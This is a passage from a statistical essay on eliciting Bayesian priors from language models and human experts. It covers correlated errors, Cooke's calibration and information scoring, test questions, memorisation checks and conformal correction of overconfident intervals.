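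In their more informative sets, the models got the direction of every effect right, for example that adding water weakens concrete. Many of the priors were too narrow, especially for heart disease, and some of the cautious ones were far too wide. All three models assigned more confidence to the more informative set, at 60% to 70%, but that set was closer to the data in only three of six comparisons, no better than chance. The priors did not significantly improve predictions, which is unsurprising with so many cases.

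For the effect of being male on heart disease, ChatGPT and Claude gave the same prior, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale. The data pointed to a larger effect, and the prior was too narrow to accommodate it. Both models cited the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study, and reviews of other research. ChatGPT started from published odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5, while Claude assumed that men have twice the risk and took the logarithm of two.

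Claude's step may explain part of the error. Doubling a risk roughly doubles the odds only when a disease is rare, and 46% of these patients had heart disease. Doubling a risk from 30% to 60%, for example, multiplies the odds by 3.5, a log-odds effect of 1.25. Riegler and colleagues point out that the unusual mix of patients could also make the data unrepresentative of the effect in the general population.

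An analyst who treated the two answers as independent and multiplied their densities would reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.21, making a prior that was already too narrow even narrower. Riegler and colleagues repeated the prompts and got consistent values, so repetition would not have revealed the problem.

### Human panels share sources too

Surgeons read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so their errors are also related. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) offers a method that allows for dependence, and *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. But most mathematical methods for combining expert judgements still assume that the experts are independent, according to *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple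 experts* (Wilson, 2017).

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured the dependence between experts in panels that had answered questions with known answers. They recorded only whether each expert's median was above or below the truth. They could reject the hypothesis that the experts were independent in about half of the panels. One panel of eight experts estimated how material from a nuclear accident would disperse. All eight medians were too low on eight of its 23 questions. If the experts had erred independently, each at their own usual rate, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

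The average correlation in that panel was 0.55, and in a panel of five property investment managers it was 0.32. These figures use only the direction of errors, not their size, so they aren't directly comparable with Zou and Liu's. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the correlations between the full errors would be about 0.76 and 0.48. Eight experts would then provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and five managers about as much as 1.7. By that rough calculation, human panels also provide much less information than their size suggests, but a second person still adds more than a second answer from a model.

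Multiplying would be risky for these panels too. Kallen and Cooke tested a formula that takes the experts' correlation into account but otherwise behaves much like multiplication. On a calibration score where higher is better, it got 0.0001 for the nuclear panel, compared with 0.15 for giving the experts equal weight. For the managers, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. Equal weighting did better in both cases even though it makes no attempt to model the dependence. (Cooke also developed a way to weight experts by their past performance.)

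Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, concludes from data on panels of human experts that how closely the experts agree does not predict how well the panel performs either. He also finds that experts' medians are modestly dependent on one another, but that whether one expert's 90% interval captures the truth depends much less on whether another's does.

People and models may differ most in how much an analyst gains by asking a second person or model. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of people estimating correlations, found that averaging over more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging several estimates from one expert. A second surgeon can add information because they have usually treated different patients. Two language models have probably been trained on many of the same papers, and in Zou and Liu's data, asking a second model was little better than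 asking the first one again.

An analyst could try to make a panel of models more like a panel of surgeons by giving each model different evidence, such as infection records from a different region, which could lead to different answers. But the models' similar training would still shape how they interpret the records, so the analyst should average their priors unless questions with known answers show that their errors are close to independent.

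## Test questions with known answers

Comparing a panel's answers with one another can't reveal an error that every member shares. To find such an error, the analyst needs questions whose answers he knows and the respondents don't. The methods for human experts use a separate check against known outcomes for this, which is the fourth of their premises. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known version of this check, called the classical model, in the late 1980s.

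### Scoring an expert

Each expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of test questions from her own field, often about ten of them, as well as for the questions the analyst really wants answered. Her three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges. If she is calibrated, the truth falls into those ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts the hits in each range and calculates:

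statistic = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

Here N is the number of questions, s_k is the share of true values in range k, and p_k is the share expected from a calibrated expert. Suppose a surgeon answers 20 questions and the true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times into the four ranges. A calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. The surgeon's statistic is:

2 × 20 × (2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)) ≈ 12.4

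If an expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which exceeds 12.4 only about 0.6% of the time. That p-value, 0.006, is her calibration score. The overconfident surgeon with 59% coverage would get the same hits on average. The table shows how quickly the score falls.

| Hits in the four ranges | Statistic | Calibration score |
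|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 1, 5, 13, 1 | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

Calibration alone would reward the registrar who gives the same wide prior for every hospital, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the range that spans all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. He then compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that range:

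information = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / r_k)

The r_k are the shares of the range's width that fall between her quantiles. If the range for one hospital's infection rate runs from 2% to 14%, quantiles of 6%, 8% and 10% give an information score of 0.70. Changing them to 7%, 8% and 9% halves the width of the interval and roughly doubles the score, to 1.31.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. Suppose the surgeon with 4, 6, 6 and 4 hits averages 1.31 for information, and a more cautious colleague with 2, 8, 8 and 2 hits averages 0.70. The surgeon's weight is 0.008 and her colleague's is 0.43, so when the analyst averages their distributions, the colleague's gets 98% of the total weight. The analyst also drops anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which he chooses to give the combined distribution the highest possible score on the test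 questions.

The method does not change the experts' answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers take "calibration" to mean adjusting an instrument. Weights can only select and mix what the experts have said, which is a serious limit for language models. If every model on a panel states intervals that are far too narrow, and they all err in the same direction, no set of weights will produce a calibrated prior.

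### Whether the weights work

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. For each panel, they created imaginary experts by randomly shuffling the real experts' answers to each question. If luck explained the differences, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, but 20 did. This means some experts are better calibrated than others, at least across the questions in one sitting.

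In 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, performance weights beat equal weights on the questions used to set them. But the analyst chose the weights to do well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that such a comparison may not show how well the weights work for priors on other quantities.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on new questions by removing one test question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the questions in each of 13 larger studies in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26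 comparisons.

Cooke objects that removing questions one at a time tilts the weights towards whoever got the missing question wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, so they get equal weight and the weighted average is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who expects heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the weighted average gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the missing head also gets a probability of 0.32.

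This is a sound objection, and later tests that held out larger groups of questions favoured performance weights. With weights set on 80% of the questions, performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies and in 42 of the 49 that Cooke and his co-authors analysed. But the average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), so the advantage came entirely from narrower distributions.

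Neither average provides much evidence about calibration, because the held-out sets were tiny. A study with ten test questions leaves two for checking, and a combination whose 90% interval misses one of the two still scores 0.19. The weights could also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received some weight for at least one choice of 13 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which 13 questions the analyst used.

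### From test questions to target questions

An analyst who uses test questions assumes that they resemble the target questions, and so expects a respondent's 90% intervals to contain the truth about as often on the targets as they did on the test questions. The resemblance is the weak premise. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a direct test is rarely possible, because the analyst would have to observe the target quantities, and he consulted experts because he couldn't.

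*Expert Elicitation*, an article on the classical model, points out that experts are needed where other data do not exist. Test questions therefore differ systematically from target questions, because somebody has already measured their answers. Measured quantities are probably easier to estimate, since people write about them. This difference in difficulty is likely to be larger for a language model, because it learns mainly from what people have written.

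Cooke's remedy is to draw the questions from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. That suggests the scores reflect knowledge of the subject, which an almanac question about whiskey would not test. Good questions take work to find. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the researchers often spent more time agreeing on the test questions than producing them.

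There is evidence that a language model's calibration in one subject does not carry over to another. In OpenEstimate, the same models were overconfident about finance and underconfident about wages. An analyst who wants a prior for infection rates after bowel surgery should therefore test the model on infection rates, preferably after similar operations.

But closely related questions tend to have related answers. Suppose a calibrated surgeon gives intervals for infection rates at 17 hospitals, and that year the health service starts counting infections for longer after surgery. All 17 recorded rates may come out higher than she expected, and this one change in counting would make her look badly miscalibrated.

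Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studies how calibration scores change when the test questions, which Cooke calls "seed variables", are related. In simulations with related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

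The simplest correction reduces the statistic in proportion to the effective number of questions. If the surgeon's 20 questions counted as only 12, her statistic would fall from 12.4 to 7.5 and her score would rise from 0.006 to 0.06, which is much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Some of the 530 experts with poor scores may have been unlucky in the same way.

### When questions are cheap

Human studies use few questions because experts have limited patience. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning from Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. That is too many to ask of a human expert, but a language model can make them in an afternoon.

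Cooke's calibration score stops being useful with so many questions because it is a p-value, which depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the error. An expert whose true values fall into the four ranges in the proportions 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% scores 0.62 with 20 questions and 0.0005 with 200. With thousands, even a slightly miscalibrated model will score practically zero. The analyst should look at coverage and the four proportions instead.

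More questions from one field also stop helping after a point. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ in where the truth falls within a calibrated respondent's distributions, then:

effective number of questions < 3.68 / ρ

With a ρ of 0.25, even a million questions provide less information than 15 independent ones. An analyst testing a model on infection rates would learn more by spreading questions over many operations, countries and years than by adding hospitals from one annual report.

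### Knowledge or memory

A more serious problem is that the answers may be in the model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 80% of the test questions, and its 95% intervals contain the truth for only 40% of the rest. Its measured coverage will be 88%, which looks nearly calibrated, but its coverage will be only 40% on target questions whose answers nobody has published.

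OpenEstimate and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reduced the risk that a model would remember the answers by asking for statistics that the researchers calculated from raw data. In regression, standard datasets and the signs of their coefficients appear in hundreds of tutorials, so a model could produce a good prior by remembering a tutorial. Zou and Liu went further in their study of regression priors and used several controls, each of which rules out a different kind of memory.

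| Control | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the variables' names | Claude Opus 4.7 gave its default prior, and the improvement in predictions disappeared | Any prior of this general shape would have helped | The names might prompt either understanding or recall |
| Use New York house sales recorded in May and June 2026 | The prior still improved predictions | The model remembered these sales | It might remember how size or age affected prices in earlier years |
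| Attach the descriptions to the wrong columns | The prior followed the descriptions | The model ignored the descriptions and relied on the columns | It might recall what usually goes with each description |
| Derive coefficients from formulas | The signs were right and the sizes were wrong | The model remembered the coefficients | It might remember the formulas |

The New York data were 1,434 sales, all made after the models in the study were trained. With 20 cases to learn from, the prior's prediction error was 5.7% lower than that of a prior from the same model with the names hidden. Using sales from after training is the strongest of the four controls against memorised data, but what drives house prices changes slowly, so old knowledge of it would still apply in 2026.

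For the third control, Zou and Liu gave the New York columns neutral names and shuffled the descriptions 20 times. The prior followed the descriptions every time. If the model were ignoring the descriptions, this would happen by chance about once in a million tries. But when they kept the real names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems.

The formulas covered the pressure drop along a pipe, the speed at which particles settle in a fluid, and a firm's costs. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but didn't include the formula. The model's prior means correlated with the correct coefficients at 0.93 to 0.99, and it gave every irrelevant variable a mean of exactly zero.

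These controls test the centres of the priors or the predictions based on them, not whether the stated widths are right. Apart from the hidden names, they all rely on one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To apply the same idea to coverage, an analyst could turn off web search, ask the model for hospitals' infection rates before the next annual report comes out, and compare its coverage with that for earlier years. If coverage were much lower on the new figures, memory would be a likely explanation for the difference.

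### When the model changes

A surgeon's habits of judgment probably change slowly, so her record from last year is still some evidence of how she judges now. A company can replace a model in a day, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. Epstein and colleagues list one of the models in FermiEval under a label ending in "latest", which can refer to a different version a few months later.

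No study described here measured the same model's coverage before and after an update. The closest evidence compares different models in the same family. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 95% intervals from GPT-5.2 contained the true value 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a smaller model in the same family. The gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku was much larger. If an update changed coverage by as much as that gap, earlier measurements would not apply to the updated model.

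Model updates can also spoil test questions. The New York sales were new to the models that Zou and Liu tested, but a later model may have them in its training data. The analyst should record the exact model version tested, keep some questions unpublished, and repeat the test after every change to the model.

### Conformal prediction

If test questions show that a model's intervals are too narrow, the analyst can widen them. Conformal prediction is a method for working out by how much. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* uses a version that measures each error relative to the width of the stated interval. For test question i, with true value y_i, central estimate ŷ_i and an interval from l_i to u_i, the score is:

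s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i| / (u_i − l_i)

A score above 0.5 means that the truth lies outside a symmetric interval. With n test questions and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the analyst sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. He calls that score q. The interval for a new question is then:

ŷ ± q × (u − l)

Suppose nine test questions give scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4, and the analyst wants 80% intervals. Then k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and q is the eighth-smallest score, 1.5. If the model estimates a new hospital's infection rate at 8%, with an interval from 7% to 9%, the interval is 2 points wide. The corrected interval is 8 ± 1.5 × 2, or 5% to 11%.

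The reasoning is the same as in the example of Burma's population. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the nine test questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is an 80% chance that it is one of the eight smallest of the ten. This holds however the model's errors are distributed and whatever the reason for its overconfidence.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used 30% of the answers to calculate a separate correction for each model, effort level and dataset, then checked the corrections on the other 70%. Coverage rose from between 9% and 44% to near 95% in most cases. The method reaches its target coverage whether or not the errors are systematic, so this result doesn't show that the overconfidence is systematic, although the paper takes it as confirmation.

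The corrections were also larger than the paper says. It reports values of q between 2 and 5 and concludes that the intervals must be 2 to 5 times as wide. By its own formula, the new interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide.

The paper recommends at least 15 test questions per group, which is too few for 95% intervals because k would be 16 and there would be only 15 scores. At least 19 questions are needed, and q is then the largest score. With 30 questions, the most that any group in the study had, q is still the largest score, so one very bad answer could determine the whole correction. Even if the questions are independent, a correction based on 30 of them has about a 5% chance of giving coverage below 90%.

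Epstein and colleagues used a different score in FermiEval, the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval:

s_i = max(l_i − y_i, y_i − u_i)

They then moved both ends of every interval outwards by the same amount. Their dataset had 500 questions for calculating the correction and 500 for checking it. Coverage of 99% intervals rose from about 65% to about 99%. The interval score improved by 25% on average for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals.

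Adding a fixed amount makes sense in FermiEval, where every answer is a power of ten, but the same amount would not suit both an infection rate and a salary. Multiplying avoids that problem, but it relies on the model stating wider intervals for less certain answers, which happened only some of the time in OpenEstimate.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires the test and target questions to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing systematically distinguishes the two groups. Both studies drew their test questions and the questions they used to check the method from the same pool, which comes close to meeting this condition by design. Their results show that the method works when the condition holds, but not that a correction based on wages would work for infection rates, or that one based on published rates would work for unpublished ones. If the model remembers some of the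 test answers, the correction will be too small.

Coverage is also guaranteed only on average over all the questions. On the US health survey, models did much better on rare conditions than on common ones. If the survey had equal numbers of each, a single correction could reach 95% coverage by covering all the rare conditions and only 90% of the common ones. An analyst can calculate a separate correction for each group, as *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* did for each dataset, but then each group needs at least 19 questions of its own.

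The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the intervals will be narrow enough to use. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of adults have a certain condition, with a 95% interval from 14% to 22%. If q is 5, the corrected interval extends 40 points on either side of the estimate, so after cutting off negative values it runs from 0% to 58%. That range may accurately reflect how unreliable the estimate is, but a doctor could have guessed a range that wide without a model. In FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's corrected 90% intervals had an average score of 20.8. Intervals that always spanned two powers of ten and always contained the true answer would score 2.

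A Bayesian analysis also needs a whole distribution, but conformal prediction gives one interval at a time. In the example with nine questions, the corrected 80% interval of 5% to 11% fits a normal distribution with mean 8% and standard deviation 2.3 points, but it also fits many distributions with heavier tails. The analyst can correct several intervals, at 50%, 80% and 95%, and fit a distribution to their endpoints, but still has the usual problem of choosing the tails.

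### Whose prior it is

Stael von Holstein and Matheson end their interview by asking whether the subject would base his own bets on the final curve. A recalibrated prior might well fail that test. If the analyst asked the model about the same condition in a new conversation, it would probably give something like 14% to 22% again.

The recalibrated prior is better understood as the analyst's own belief, given what the model said and how often it has been wrong. The analyst corrects the model's stated prior as he would correct a thermometer that he knows reads two degrees too high. The recalibrated prior is enough for use in a separate statistical model, but a language model that makes the decisions itself may still act on its original narrow interval.

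Another option is to show the model its record on the test questions and ask it to revise its intervals. The nearest human equivalent is training, which Stael von Holstein and Matheson prefer to adjusting a subject's answers. The revised intervals would at least be the model's own answers. But the model might widen every interval because the prompt implies that it should, and the analyst would need new test questions to check whether the revision helped.

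### Reaching τ

Estimates of the between-group standard deviation τ from many past studies can serve as the answers to test questions, although nobody observes τ itself. The analyst can then correct the model's intervals for τ in the same way as its intervals for other quantities.

The corrected interval has the right coverage for the next estimate of τ, but it is too wide for τ itself. With the earlier figures of 0.5 points for the respondent's errors and 0.35 for the error in an estimate from 17 hospitals, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.35²), or 0.61, so the corrected intervals are about 22% wider than they need to be. The excess width makes the intervals conservative, and larger groups of hospitals reduce it.

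Alternatively, the analyst can correct the model's answers about the typical gap between two hospitals and convert them to τ. He can calculate real gaps from published rates, but he has to allow for chance, which makes small hospitals look more different than they are. The 136 pairs among 17 hospitals count as only one test question, so he needs at least 19 separate sets of hospitals for a 95% interval.

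Those sets also have to resemble the one he cares about. He is most likely to need a model's prior for τ in a country that keeps no records of surgical infections, but his test questions can only come from countries that keep them.
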